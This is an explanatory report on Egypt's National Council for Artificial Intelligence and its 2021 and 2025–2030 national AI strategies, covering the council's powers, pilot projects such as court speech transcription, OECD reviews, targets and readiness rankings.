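# Egypt's National Council for Artificial Intelligence and the national AI strategy, 2019–2026

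## The council, its members and its powers

The National Council for Artificial Intelligence (NCAI) is the Egyptian government body that writes the national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) and oversees how ministries carry it out. The cabinet approved its creation in November 2019 and made the Minister of Communications and Information Technology its chair. The president launched the council's first strategy in 2021, and the council issued its second, for 2025–2030, in January 2025. In January 2026 the cabinet agreed to extend the council's remit to quantum computing and other emerging technologies.

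President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi gave the official reasons for the council in a foreword to its first strategy, the *National AI Strategy*. He wanted Egypt to build its own AI industry, lead its region in the field and become an active player worldwide. The council also had a more practical task, which Daily News Egypt's *Egypt's national AI council discusses using technology in agriculture, irrigation* (2020) described as coordinating the authorities concerned so that they would arrive at one strategy. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) and the Ministry of Higher Education had already written a version in 2019, which is why some sources date the first strategy to that year.

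Under the definition the council adopted, a national AI strategy is a coordinated set of government policies meant to maximise the benefits of AI and minimise its costs to the economy and society, usually over three to ten years. As a plan, it has no legal force until a ministry, the cabinet or parliament acts on it.

Several other bodies carry out much of the work. MCIT leads on the strategy and runs the Applied Innovation Center (AIC), set up in 2020, which builds the government's AI applications. According to Daily News Egypt's *Egypt makes great strides in implementing AI national strategy*, the center's first projects covered machine translation, early detection of a diabetic eye disease, and calculation of crops' irrigation needs. The Information Technology Industry Development Agency (ITIDA) promotes Egypt's technology companies, partly through funding and start-up programmes. The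 National Telecom Regulatory Authority (NTRA) licenses data centres.

Three technical terms recur in Egypt's plans. A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to understand and produce language. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the chips most often used to train and run AI models. A data centre is a building that houses many connected computers and GPUs to store and process data.

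### Founding and legal position

On 21 November 2019, the cabinet, led by Prime Minister Mostafa Madbouly, approved a draft resolution to establish the council. Decree No. 2889 of November 2019 established it, according to *TMT 2025*, a guide to Egyptian technology law (Shehata, Kamel and colleagues, 2025).

Accounts differ on where the decree placed the council. Egypt Today's *Cabinet approves establishing national artificial intelligence council* (2019) described a body that "follows the Cabinet", probably a literal translation of the Arabic for "is attached to". Shehata and colleagues put it under the ministry. So does an entry last updated in April 2023, the OECD's *National Council for AI*, which records that the council reports to a ministry. (The OECD, or Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is an intergovernmental body that sets policy standards. Egypt is not a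 member but signed up to its AI principles in 2021.)

None of these accounts quotes the decree, so the council's formal status is unconfirmed, but the cabinet's actions support the first version. The cabinet created the council in 2019, and the cabinet, not the minister, decided to change its name and remit in 2026. Most likely, the council formally belongs to the cabinet and MCIT runs it in practice. This arrangement was already visible at the 2019 meeting that created the council, where, Egypt Today reported, the cabinet authorised the communications minister to sign agreements with Microsoft, ESRI, VMware and Teradata. The ministry itself would pay for them over four financial years.

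### Members and the Technical Committee

The official descriptions of the council name its chair but not its other members or the ministries that hold seats. They give only the kinds of members, and these vary. Egypt Today wrote in 2019 of "a number of ministers" and the heads of bodies concerned. In the first strategy, the National Council for Artificial Intelligence also listed representatives of the private sector and independent experts. The OECD entry of 2023 lists only government representatives and a technical secretariat. The OECD (2024), in a longer review of Egypt's AI policy, returned to the wider description and explained that the permanent members invite outside experts to meetings depending on the topic. This may explain some of the inconsistency, since some descriptions could count these experts as part of the council while others leave them out.

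The nearest thing to a list of names is an appendix to the first strategy, which credits twelve main contributors. It is no substitute for a membership list, but it does give an idea of the circle around the council at the start. Four came from government:

- Amr Talaat, the communications minister and first chair
- Khaled El Attar, a deputy minister for digital transformation
- Golestan Radwan, the minister's adviser for AI
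- Essam Ashour, an ambassador at the foreign ministry

Six were academics: Gamal Darwish and Amir Attiya of Cairo University, Ibrahim Moawad of Ain Shams University, Samhaa El Beltagy of New Giza University, Nagla Rizk of the American University in Cairo and Mohamed Zahran of New York University. The other two, Islam Zekry of the Commercial International Bank and Ahmed Abaza of the AI company Synapse Analytics, worked in business.

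The council's Technical Committee drafted the strategy, working from the two ministries' 2019 version and taking advice from independent experts and private companies. The OECD described it as a committee of AI experts and recommended that Egypt draw on its advice when revising the strategy. The council did not say which of the twelve contributors, if any, served on the committee.

Less is public about who shaped the second edition. *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Egypt* (2026), by the Egyptian rights group AFTE, found that the second edition names no experts. It also found that the government had consulted technology companies, technocrats, state institutions and international initiatives on AI, but not parliament or civil society. The OECD's *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) lists public consultation among the ways Egypt involved outsiders,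 but Egypt's own national contact point supplied that entry, which gives no details of any public consultation. The OECD's analysts had made a milder version of AFTE's criticism two years earlier, when they advised Egypt to involve civil society more and to consult citizens.

### What the council can do

In the first strategy the National Council for Artificial Intelligence set out eight responsibilities:

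- outlining the national AI strategy
- devising a way to follow up its implementation
- identifying national priorities for AI applications
- recommending policies and plans on the technical, legal and economic framework for AI
- reviewing regional and international cooperation
- identifying AI applications that offer smart, safe and sustainable services
- reviewing international protocols and agreements on AI
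- recommending programmes to train people and support the AI industry

None of the council's eight duties gives it the power to issue binding rules, license or fine companies, or spend public money. The council described itself as in charge of "outlining, implementing and governing" the strategy, but none of the duties goes as far as implementing it, and in practice MCIT and the AIC do that work. The OECD classes the council as a coordination or advisory body that monitors AI policy, which fits the eight duties well.

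Money is the clearest limit on the council's power. Egyptian officials told the OECD that most of the strategy's budget, in place since 2020, went to MCIT, and that no clear mandate set out how other ministries should contribute to AI projects. Because this account comes from the officials themselves, it is fairly strong evidence that the council could ask the agriculture or health ministry for help but had little means of requiring it. The OECD also found that the strategy had no dedicated public budget and that it was unclear how money was divided between projects.

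The council has since approved more measures. According to the Egyptian Gazette's *Egypt advances AI strategy, digital governance* (2026), it met on 11 March 2026 and approved an executive plan for the second edition and 56 indicators to track progress. It also endorsed putting the government's open data policy into effect, formed a temporary committee on access to data, and adopted a governance plan for the year that includes guidelines on AI applications for children. Cairo Governorate published almost the same text, so both probably draw on a government press release. The account mentions neither a budget for the plan nor duties for other ministries, so there is no sign that the gap the OECD identified had closed.

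The council's approval can still have influence inside government. According to Al-Dostor's *مصر تعتمد تقرير إنجازات الذكاء الاصطناعي للنصف الأول من 2026* (2026), the council's September 2026 meeting discussed presidential instructions on how government bodies should use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). It also discussed a guide for government purchases of AI systems and a policy on responsible use. If the president or the cabinet orders ministries to follow such documents, officials will have to comply, but the obligation will come from that order rather than the council's approval.

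Rules for companies and citizens need legislation. Parliament passed Egypt's 2020 data protection law, which covers personal data that AI systems use. AFTE reported that, as of July 2026, members of parliament had proposed several AI bills and the government was drafting its own. AFTE criticizes the existing charters and guidelines for referring to rights in general terms and giving people no concrete obligations on which to base a claim for redress. The council cannot create such obligations by itself because its powers are only advisory.

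### A wider remit and a new chair

The cabinet decided on 14 January 2026 to widen the council's remit. Middle East AI News' *Egypt adds quantum computing to AI council mandate* gave the new name as the National Council for Artificial Intelligence, Quantum Computing, and Emerging Technologies, and reported that the remit would also cover biotechnology. (Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to tackle some problems that ordinary computers handle badly.) The stated purpose was to set up regulatory and ethical frameworks for these technologies, support start-ups and make Egypt more competitive.

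It is harder to establish whether a formal decree followed. In May 2026 Digital Policy Alert, an online tracker of technology policy, listed the January change as "under deliberation". In November its entry *Cabinet approved establishment of National Council for Artificial Intelligence* listed the change as "in force". No decree number or published text has been found, and the new label may reflect the council's activity more than any new legal document. In practice the change has taken effect. The Egyptian Gazette described the March meeting as the first under the new mandate, and by September Al-Dostor was using the new name. At the September meeting the council also reviewed the outline of a national quantum computing strategy for 2027–2030, with plans for training, research, access to equipment and practical applications.

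Talaat had chaired the council since its early days, including at its second meeting on 5 December 2020, which Daily News Egypt covered. Middle East AI News still named Talaat as chair when it reported the January decision. By 11 March, Raafat Hindy (also spelled Hindi) was communications minister and was chairing the council, so the handover took place in the eight weeks between.

On 10 June 2026, *MCIT*, an article in the Middle East Observer (Moawad, 2026), referred to an "Acting Minister of Communications" who had addressed a Senate committee. However, the reports from March and September both give Hindy the full title, and neither suggests a temporary appointment, so "acting" is most likely an error.

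### The planning ministry's work with the OECD

In September 2026 a second ministry appeared to be working on a national AI strategy. On 8 September Al-Shorouk's *وزير التخطيط يعلن تفاصيل الاستراتيجية الوطنية للذكاء الاصطناعي بالتعاون مع OECD* (2026) reported that the planning minister was announcing details of "the national AI strategy" in cooperation with the OECD. Five days later Whitehead's *Egypt Begins OECD Work on a National AI Strategy* (2026) reported that the minister had described "intensive cooperation" with the OECD to develop one. Whitehead noted in the headline that Egypt was already running such a strategy.

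The planning ministry has long handled much of Egypt's business with the OECD, which helps explain its part in this. Egypt and Italy co-chair an OECD governance programme for the Middle East and North Africa, and the planning minister, Ahmed Rostom, represents Egypt in that role, according to Egypt Independent's *Planning minister* (2026). His ministry also houses the unit for the Egypt Country Programme, a three-year package of reforms that Egypt and the OECD agreed in October 2021. The OECD produced its 2024 review of Egypt's AI policy under that programme, with MCIT as its main partner on the substance. The review urged Egypt to add funding plans, targets and reporting timelines to its strategy.

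On 3 October 2026, Al-Dostor's *وزير التخطيط يبحث مع "OECD" إطلاق المرحلة الثانية للبرنامج القُطري* (2026) reported that the planning minister and the OECD were discussing a second phase of the Country Programme. The AI work may well belong to that phase, as a follow-up to the 2024 review. If so, "formulating a strategy" would be a loose description of help with the existing strategy. Alternatively, the planning ministry may want a separate document. No public statement makes clear which is the case, or whether the council is involved. The second edition has not lapsed, and the council approved a progress report on it in late September, about two weeks after the planning minister's announcement.

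## The first strategy and what it achieved, 2020–2024

The OECD dates Egypt's first AI strategy to 2019, the year of the two ministries' version. The government's second edition gives both 2020, perhaps because the first phase began that year, and May 2021, when the president launched the strategy. The launched text dates from November 2020 or later, since it includes a count of Egyptian research papers from that month.

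The National Council for Artificial Intelligence organised the strategy under four pillars:

- **AI for government:** automating government work and using AI in official decisions
- **AI for development:** applying AI in important parts of the economy
- **Capacity building:** teaching AI to everyone from schoolchildren to professionals
- **International activities:** representing African and Arab positions and joining international projects

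Governance, data, infrastructure and the "ecosystem" of companies, universities and civil society were the four "enablers" that supported the pillars. For phase 1 the council chose five priority sectors: agriculture, water and the environment; healthcare; Arabic language processing; economic planning; and manufacturing and infrastructure. It was often trying to address a specific local problem. Egypt had few pathologists and radiologists, for example, so in healthcare the council favoured software for early diagnosis. Agriculture employed about a third of the workforce, so the council wanted better harvests and irrigation rather than automation that would eliminate jobs.

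The council left plans for computing power out of the strategy, but warned that no hyperscaler (a company that runs very large cloud data centres, such as Microsoft or Google) had a data centre in Egypt. This was a serious obstacle because Egyptian rules stopped data from leaving the country.

Phase 1, from 2020 to the end of 2022, was meant to prove that AI was useful. A second three-year phase would concentrate on research and a wider market, and a third would run until 2030. The council promised to publish details of the later phases. The strategy's second edition, which the government describes as the start of the second phase, came out two years after phase 1 ended.

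### How pilot projects were meant to work

The strategy called for a centre of excellence to run AI projects, a role that the AIC took on. Staff would first score each idea from 1 to 5 for feasibility, importance and urgency. One question about importance was whether the project would improve Egypt's place in international AI rankings. The best ideas would go on to a trial, and those that succeeded would go into full use.

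In the standard process, MCIT and a "beneficiary", such as another ministry or a company, agreed on a problem to solve. MCIT then invited bids and signed a contract with an Egyptian or foreign technology company. Staff from all three built the pilot. The beneficiary supplied knowledge of the subject, and the technology company trained the Egyptian staff. The partners shared the intellectual property. Usually the government could use the product inside Egypt and the technology company could sell it abroad.

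The council also allowed MCIT to buy a finished product and have Egyptian staff shadow the supplier, to hold a competition with prize money to fund the winning idea, or to have a small unit build a quick prototype.

The OECD found two problems with this model. A project started only when a ministry or another public body asked for it, and some government bodies lacked even a basic awareness of what AI could do. Each project also needed its own budget approval, which could halt work even when money was available.

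### Targets for phase 1

Most of the strategy's main initiatives had a numerical target, but few had their own deadline. The implied deadline was the end of phase 1. A separate timetable spread the work from late 2020 to 2023, but the council described it as subject to change.

The targets for the five priority sectors add up to at least 19 pilots, with three in use at full scale. The council also wanted at least ten pilots a year across government but did not say whether the two totals overlapped. The table compares some of the targets with the OECD's account, which is based largely on information from 2022 and 2023.

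| Phase 1 target | What the OECD reported |
|---|---|
| Agriculture: five pilots, one at full scale | Several tools for mapping land use and crops |
| Healthcare: five pilots, one at full scale | A telemedicine platform and an application to screen for diabetic eye disease |
| Arabic language and culture: five pilots, one at full scale | A speech transcription system in use in courts |
| Economic planning, and manufacturing and infrastructure: two pilots each | No completed project named |
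| Ten new AI start-ups a year | 21 AI start-ups active in 2021, all but two founded after 2016 |
| At least 5,000 graduates a year from new postgraduate programmes | 600 people trained by the end of 2022 on one nine-month programme |
| Ten new AI departments or colleges | Eight universities with AI faculties |
| Cooperation agreements with ten countries | Agreements with Singapore and France, and others not named |

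The AIC had six more projects under way and five close to agreement, but the council probably missed its targets for pilots. This is uncertain because the OECD did not set out to check the targets and may have left out projects that other bodies ran. The government's summary of results in the second edition does not give the number of pilots.

The strategy's monitoring chapter lists dozens of things to measure, including research papers, projects in use and graduates' average salaries, but sets no targets or deadlines for them. The main figure for Egypt is a forecast that AI would add $42.7 billion to the economy in 2030, or 7.7% of GDP. The council used a forecast for Saudi Arabia to illustrate the effect on individual industries.

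### Speech recognition in the courts

One pilot that did reach users was a system that transcribes speech in court. It was still a plan in December 2021, when the president discussed it with the justice minister, according to Egypt Today's *Egyptian president urges continuing automation of Registry offices nationwide* (2021). The AIC built the system, and by the time of the OECD's review, courts were using it to transcribe judges' sentences. The Egyptian Presidency's *President El-Sisi Follows-up on Litigation System Developments* (2023) described a May 2023 meeting about expanding its use in hearings.

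On 29 August 2024 the justice and communications ministries agreed to install the AI transcription system in all criminal and economic courtrooms (Hashem 2024, *Egypt to integrate AI transcription tools in courtrooms*). The agreement included special applications for 66 courtrooms that review and renew pretrial detention.

The ministers later launched a system for remote detention hearings at a court in Alexandria, with automatic transcripts of lawyers' arguments, defendants' statements and rulings. Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt launches AI-powered remote litigation system* is undated but names Talaat as communications minister, which places the launch before March 2026. The pilot had reached real courts, but the nationwide rollout was still to come, and there is no sign that the system was running at full scale by the end of 2024, two years after phase 1 ended.

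In the second edition, the government claims that the system recognises spoken Egyptian Arabic with 94.1% accuracy, the highest in the world. It does not name the test, recordings, scoring method or any rival systems. Amwal Al Ghad later reported accuracy of over 96%, also without naming a test.

The meaning of the 94.1% accuracy figure depends on the scoring method. Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If "accuracy" means 100% minus this rate, 94.1% means about six errors per hundred words. If it refers to individual letters, the share of wrong words could be much higher.

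Egyptian Arabic can be hard for speech recognition systems. *Almieyar* (2026), an independent test across Arabic dialects, found word error rates between 48% and 60% on Egyptian speech for four systems, including OpenAI's Whisper. The test did not include the government's system. These results do not disprove the government's figure, because a system built for courtrooms could do much better there, especially when a judge reads out a sentence in formal Arabic. But supporting the claim that the system is the best in the world requires a test of several systems on the same recordings, and the government has not pointed to one.

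Such a test should now be easier to run. The AIC has released BelMasry, a free public platform that transcribes Egyptian Arabic, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Egypt Launches Free BelMasry AI Platform for Arabic and 50 Languages*.

### Other results the government reported

The government also reports in the second edition that it set up a high-performance computer with 68 GPUs for AI projects. It does not name the type of GPU, so the computer's power is unclear. The OECD described an MCIT supercomputer near Cairo, which AIC engineers ran for the centre's projects. This may be the same machine, but the OECD gave no GPU count. It also found that public computing facilities, including the ministry's, were often not used for AI and might need GPUs installed. Either MCIT added the 68 GPUs after the OECD gathered its information, or the OECD was speaking generally and not about this machine.

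The government lists four training programmes under the name Digital Egypt Generations. Two are for schoolchildren, one trains university students and graduates, and one pays for outstanding graduates to take a professional master's degree, with AI as only one of the subjects. The second edition gives no trainee numbers for any of the four. The OECD heard that demand for AI courses at the Information Technology Institute, a training body under MCIT, exceeded the places available. Managers of AI start-ups said junior staff were easy to find but needed more training to become proficient.

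The government also reports an increase in university AI faculties. The strategy can explain only part of the increase, because the council had already counted seven faculties that opened or changed their names in 2019 and 2020, before the president launched the strategy. The Egypt University of Informatics, which MCIT and the higher education ministry founded in 2021, is a clearer example of growth under the strategy.

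The council launched the Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI in April 2023, a few months after phase 1 ended. It has 13 general principles and 16 guidelines for putting them into practice. Under the charter, organisations should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, leave final decisions to humans and give people a way to challenge decisions that harm them.

The charter relies on existing laws for enforcement. At the time of its review, the OECD found that the government had not yet issued the regulations needed to enforce the 2020 data protection law, and that the planned enforcement body was not yet operating. The charter's commitments on personal data therefore had little legal force.

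### The OECD's 2024 review

The OECD compared Egypt's policies with its own ten AI principles from 2019. Its analysts interviewed people online in 2022, visited Egypt that November, and used data on research, investment and the movement of skilled workers. They compared Egypt with different countries on different topics. For example, Egypt produced about as many research papers per person as Brazil, India and Thailand, but fewer than Israel and Qatar.

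MCIT helped to produce the review, and the interviewees included at least five of the first strategy's twelve main contributors, so it is not a fully independent audit. The analysts did not report any tests of the AI systems. The review is therefore weak evidence that the systems work well, but it is stronger evidence of the problems, since people close to the strategy had little reason to exaggerate them.

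The main state research fund had invited proposals for AI projects only twice, in 2019 and 2020, with grants of about $100,000 spread over up to three years. Interviewees thought public funding was too small for Egypt's ambitions. The OECD recommended a national AI fund with public and private money. It also recommended giving each relevant ministry a budget and a mandate, such as carrying out one AI project.

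Developers struggled to find good, well-labelled Egyptian data. Some also said regulations made it difficult to import GPUs, which had become more expensive because the Egyptian pound had fallen. Officials did not know what AI-capable computing equipment the country had. The OECD advised them to make a national inventory of it, plan wider access for researchers and small companies, and release more government data.

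Only 1.8% of Egyptians had advanced digital skills, the lowest share among the Arab states compared. In 2021, more people with AI skills left Egypt than arrived, according to LinkedIn data. In a survey of recent graduates in computing and communications, 74% of the men had jobs but only 21% of the women did. The OECD recommended research centres that would encourage specialists to stay, more postgraduate funding, and mentoring and placements for women.

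The OECD wanted the strategy to have targets and regular reports. It also wanted Egypt to track how many companies used AI, for instance by adding questions to an existing national survey.

Some of the sharpest Egyptian criticism in the OECD review came from managers of AI start-ups, who said investors looked abroad, particularly to Europe, for advanced technology projects. A recent reform gave start-ups a 15% cost advantage in bids for public contracts, but interviewees said officials still saw start-ups as a risky choice. The OECD recorded no government reply on this point.

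Officials said Egypt had no general AI law because they considered the existing laws sufficient for the time being and feared that complex rules would discourage investment and burden small companies. The government had changed its position by January 2025, when it wrote in the strategy's second edition that an AI law was in its final stage of development, but it was still drafting the law eighteen months later.

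### Weaknesses the government acknowledged

The government lists many of the same problems in the second edition. The weaknesses it identifies include scarce or poor-quality data, inadequate research infrastructure, too little AI research and education, research that does not meet society's needs, and the supply of highly qualified senior professionals. The threats it identifies include the emigration of skilled people, the loss of jobs to AI, and policy changes that could make data harder to obtain.

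Most of this list repeats the council's analysis in the first strategy, often word for word. The problems may well have persisted, since the OECD found most of them too. But the government gives no figures showing whether any had improved or worsened since 2020, so the list is little help in judging what the first strategy changed.

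## The second edition's targets and progress towards them, 2025–2026

The president launched the first strategy in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In the second edition, the government said that the large models of late 2022 and the generative systems of 2023 had completely changed the path and pace of the AI industry. It believed large models had reset the market and given countries that had fallen behind a new chance to compete. Investors put $25.2 billion into generative AI in 2023, nearly nine times as much as in 2022, although private investment in AI as a whole fell.

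The clearest result is the plan for a national foundation model, a general AI model that developers can adapt to many uses. The first strategy treated Arabic language processing as one of five priority sectors, while the second edition makes an Egyptian model part of the national vision. The published file still contains some text from an earlier draft that went further, including a mission statement that would have based the whole AI industry on "National Arabic Large Models".

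UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, worked with MCIT on an assessment of Egypt's readiness for AI, with European Union funding. The assessment's recommendations went into the new strategy, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report*.

### Six pillars and 21 initiatives

The government divided the second edition into six themes, or pillars, and 21 numbered initiatives:

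- **Governance (two initiatives):** an AI law and a body to enforce it, a centre for responsible AI, detailed guidelines for the 2023 charter, and Arab and African AI strategies with joint projects
- **Technology (three):** the national Arabic model, research grants and better laboratories, and a system for granting patents on AI inventions
- **Data (four):** national rules for managing data, Arabic datasets for priority sectors, a portal for open government data, and a platform for reporting data breaches and misuse
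- **Infrastructure (four):** data centres, cloud computing, faster networks and energy efficiency
- **Ecosystem (four):** finance and incubators for start-ups, at least three research laboratories funded by industry, technology transfer offices in at least five universities, and school lessons and publicity about AI
- **Talent (four):** student laboratories, scholarships, degrees that combine AI with other subjects, and a national system of certificates for AI specialists

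EnterpriseAM, a business news service, called the Arabic model the cornerstone of the technology pillar.

The implementation plan divides each initiative into actions and lists what each action should produce. Almost none has a deadline, a cost or a named body responsible for it. Two exceptions are the language model, which gets its own department in the AIC, and a start-up fund, which MCIT and the finance ministry are supposed to set up together. The executive plan the council approved in March 2026 may fill some of these gaps.

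The strategy is also unclear about what already exists. The government writes that it has established a national platform to link industry with universities and built a data security framework. But the tables of planned actions still include developing the platform and drawing up privacy guidelines and security protocols.

### The main targets

The government based several targets on the Global AI Index, a ranking of countries by the British news company Tortoise Media. It set Egypt's targets for companies and business use a little above the figures for countries in or near the top 20, such as Austria and Ireland.

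| Target | Basis the government gives | Egypt's starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 AI experts by 2030 | Austria's and Germany's numbers, adjusted for population | 1,401 according to the notes, but about 15,000 if the number is to "double" |
| More than 250 AI companies | 195 in Austria and 221 in Ireland | Not given; the OECD counted 21 AI start-ups in 2021 |
| 6,000 AI publications a year | Twice the current number | About 3,000, by implication |
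| $150 million of venture capital for AI | Not given | Not given |
| AI in use at more than 10% of businesses | 8.83% in Austria and 7.88% in Ireland | Not given |
| A national AI fund of $430–860 million | 0.1–0.15% of GDP, as in other countries trying to catch up | Not given |

The government had published no evaluation against these targets by February 2026, according to the OECD entry that Egypt's contact point supplied. The main results that Al-Dostor reported from the council's September 2026 meeting include no figure for any of the six targets.

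An increase from 1,401 AI experts to 30,000 would be 21-fold, not a doubling. The government probably mixed two definitions of an expert. The 1,401 appears to be the Global AI Index's count of AI professionals, while the target also covers people in "related fields", which could include many software engineers and data analysts. Without a fixed definition, the government could report that the same workforce meets the target or misses it.

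The target is also well above what Egypt would need to match the benchmark countries. The index counted 318 AI professionals in Austria and 4,917 in Germany. With about 110 million people, Egypt would need roughly 3,800 to match Austria's rate and 6,400 to match Germany's. The government attributes the increase to the industry's growth to 250 companies, but each company would need to employ about 114 new experts on average, which is a lot for a start-up.

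**Companies and publications.** The target of 250 companies is unclear in another way. In its goals, the government promises to support the establishment of more than 250 companies, but in its list of indicators it aims for a total of more than 250. There is some encouraging but indirect evidence on publications. The OECD's *An overview of Egypt's innovation performance* found a notable rise in internationally cited scientific papers, but this covers all of science, not AI alone.

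**Contribution to GDP.** The government expects the information and communications technology (ICT) sector to contribute 7.7% of GDP by 2030, but a later chart attributes the same 7.7% to AI. The figure almost certainly refers to AI, because the government cites a study by the consultancy PwC on AI's economic impact in the Middle East, and the first strategy gave the same percentage, worth $42.7 billion, as a forecast for AI. The difference matters because the ICT sector includes telephone networks and ordinary software, so it could reach 7.7% with little help from AI. The forecast also predates the second edition, so it cannot be an estimate of what the new initiatives would add.

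**The national AI fund.** The fund's proposed range of $430–860 million doesn't match the government's formula of 0.1–0.15% of GDP. The low end implies a GDP of $430 billion, and the high end implies about $573 billion. The World Bank put Egypt's GDP at just under $400 billion in both 2023 and 2024. With a GDP of that size, the formula gives a fund of about $400–600 million, and $860 million would be about 0.22% of GDP.

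The upper figure may allow for growth, since the first strategy's forecast implies a GDP of about $555 billion in 2030. But growth measured in dollars depends on the exchange rate, and the Egyptian pound has lost much of its value in recent years.

The government does not say whether the fund is a single sum or an annual one. If it is annual, it would cost $2.2–4.3 billion over five years. The government also plans a start-up fund and a research fund, but does not say whether they would be part of the national fund. In July 2026 the World Bank pledged to support Egypt's digital economy and its adoption of AI (Whitehead, 2026, *World Bank Pledges Support for Egypt's Second National AI Strategy Rollout*). That support could help pay for parts of the strategy, but it is separate from the national fund.

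Two broader goals are difficult to measure. The government wants AI to benefit the 26% of the workforce that it considers "a marginal population", a term it does not define. It also wants 36% of the public to have access to AI products in daily life, but in its list of indicators the target is for 36% to "acknowledge AI development".

### The Capacity Assessment Framework

The government plans to measure its overall progress with the Capacity Assessment Framework (CAF), its own system for scoring a country's AI capacity out of 100. The framework groups 89 indicators, drawn from four international indices, under the strategy's six pillars. The indicators include computing equipment, internet coverage, patents, start-up success and how easily specialists can get visas. The framework then rates a country from 1 ("initial") to 5 ("optimized") in areas such as education and data quality. The strategy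 does not explain how these ratings combine into the total score.

Egypt's preliminary score was 43.6. This was slightly below Turkey (45.2) and Brazil (47.2), and well below the United Arab Emirates (56.9), Saudi Arabia (63.6), South Korea (86.1) and China (89.1). The government set goals for the first, third and fifth years:

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAF score | 43.6 | 55.1 | 68.4 | 81.7 |
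| Place in the Global AI Index | 52nd | 45th | 32nd | 20th |
| Initiatives | – | 4 | 8 | 8 |

In five years, Egypt would almost reach South Korea's starting score. The initiatives total 20, one fewer than the strategy contains, and the government does not explain the difference.

The scores and rankings are also hard to reconcile. The United Arab Emirates ranked 20th in the 2024 Global AI Index with a CAF score of 56.9, and Brazil ranked 30th with 47.2. Yet the government expects Egypt to need 81.7 points to rank 20th and 55.1 to rank 45th. Improvement by other countries could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of the 25 points at 20th place. More likely, the CAF and the index measure rather different things, and a better CAF score would not reliably produce a better ranking.

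The first-year goal was due around January 2026. The government had promised an assessment at least once a year, but the OECD entry of February 2026 lists the strategy as not evaluated, with no public results. In March, the council approved its 56 progress indicators. It is unclear whether these belong to the CAF or form a separate system.

The government dates Egypt's 52nd place in the Global AI Index to 2023 in one chapter and to 2024 in another. Both years come before the second edition, so the ranking is a starting point and cannot show whether Egypt met its first-year goal of 45th.

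### Egypt's place in the government readiness index

The government also follows the Government AI Readiness Index, which the British consultancy Oxford Insights publishes. Egypt rose from 111th in 2019 to 62nd in 2023, then slipped to 65th of 188 countries in 2024. Different sources give its 2025 rank as 41st, 51st or 52nd.

Egypt's correct rank is 52nd of 195 countries, according to the version of the Oxford Insights index released in January 2026 (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026). That version replaced one from December 2025 that contained incorrect scores and rankings. Egypt had earlier also ranked 52nd in the Global AI Index, but the match is a coincidence.

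MCIT announced that Egypt ranked 51st with a score of 57.5, according to Cairo Governorate's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025*. These figures probably come from the December version of the index. In the corrected version, Turkey ranks one place below Egypt with 58.91 points, so Egypt must have scored at least that much.

*Towards responsible use of artificial intelligence in science and research* (Farahat, 2026) gives the figure of 41st, out of 188 countries. The 188 is the previous year's total, and Ukraine is 41st in the corrected table. The paper's other details match the ministry's announcement, so "41" is most likely a mistake for "51".

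The corrected table also puts Egypt fourth in the Arab world, behind Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, rather than third as the ministry had claimed. Egypt remains first in Africa. By November 2026 the communications minister was citing a rise of 59 places, as Al-Watan's *مصر تتقدم 59 مركزا في مؤشر جاهزية الحكومات للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reported. This matches a rise from 111th to 52nd and suggests that the ministry had adopted the corrected figure.

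Part of Egypt's 13-place rise since 2024 may come from a change of method. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition measures how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, which also covers areas such as the wider economy, safety and the environment. It uses 69 indicators under a new set of six pillars, so Egypt's 2024 and 2025 ranks are not directly comparable.

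The pillar scores are more informative than the ranking. Egypt scored 100 for policy capacity, as did Australia, Serbia and the United Kingdom. This pillar covers a government's policy vision, commitment of resources and international cooperation, so publishing a new strategy can raise a country's score before any of its projects works. Egypt scored only 47.7 for AI infrastructure and the same for development and diffusion, which covers the AI industry, skills and the spread of the technology. It scored somewhat higher for governance (67.5), resilience (61.1) and public sector adoption (60.1).

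### Reported achievements in the first half of 2026

At its September 2026 meeting, the council approved a report on what the second edition had achieved in the first half of the year. Al-Dostor listed these main results:

- the launch of Sia, an educational app
- the launch of an AI assistant for the judiciary
- the development of more than 40 AI applications in government and banking
- more programmes to raise awareness of AI and teach digital skills

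The two launches correspond to the second edition's proposals for a personalised virtual tutor for students and a system to help judges with legal research and drafting. Al-Dostor did not report how many people use the products or how well they work.

The figure of 40 applications is harder to interpret. The account does not separate finished products from pilots, and some of the applications may not be in use. It is also unclear how many of the 40 were government projects, since banks may have built some of them for their own business. The number is evidence of activity, but no outside evaluation supports it, and the council that oversees the strategy also approved the report.

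The council also discussed other AIC products, including Lughat, an app for learning English. BelMasry, the centre's Egyptian Arabic platform, now has one part that turns speech into text, one that translates and one that turns text into speech.

### The AI law and rules on responsible use

The AI law is the most important promise under the governance pillar, because the council cannot make binding rules itself. The government wanted the law to put the economic benefits of AI first while protecting citizens from "high-risk or prohibited AI". Detailed regulations and a regulatory body would follow. AFTE reported that the government was still drafting the law in July 2026.

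There has been more progress on data. The second edition described a personal data protection authority as "under establishment" and said it would investigate breaches and penalise organisations that break the rules. Farahat reports that the council set up a data protection centre in 2025. It is plausible that the centre exists, but less plausible that the council set it up, because the 2020 data protection law requires the authority and the council has no power to create a regulator. In September 2025 the council also published its open data policy, which Farahat calls the first comprehensive national framework for opening up non-sensitive government data.

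In September 2026 the council considered a charter on AI and children, alongside the generative AI policy and the purchasing guide. Al-Dostor reported that the council approved the half-year progress report, but said only that it discussed or reviewed these three documents, so they may not have been final. The children's charter would cover AI systems that affect children in Egypt. It is meant to reduce the risks of harmful content, exploitation, bias and loss of privacy, while encouraging the use of AI for learning and creativity.

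In June 2026 MCIT told a Senate committee that it planned to build AI into the country's cybersecurity. Moawad described the plans as part of a broader effort to protect critical infrastructure and strengthen "digital sovereignty".

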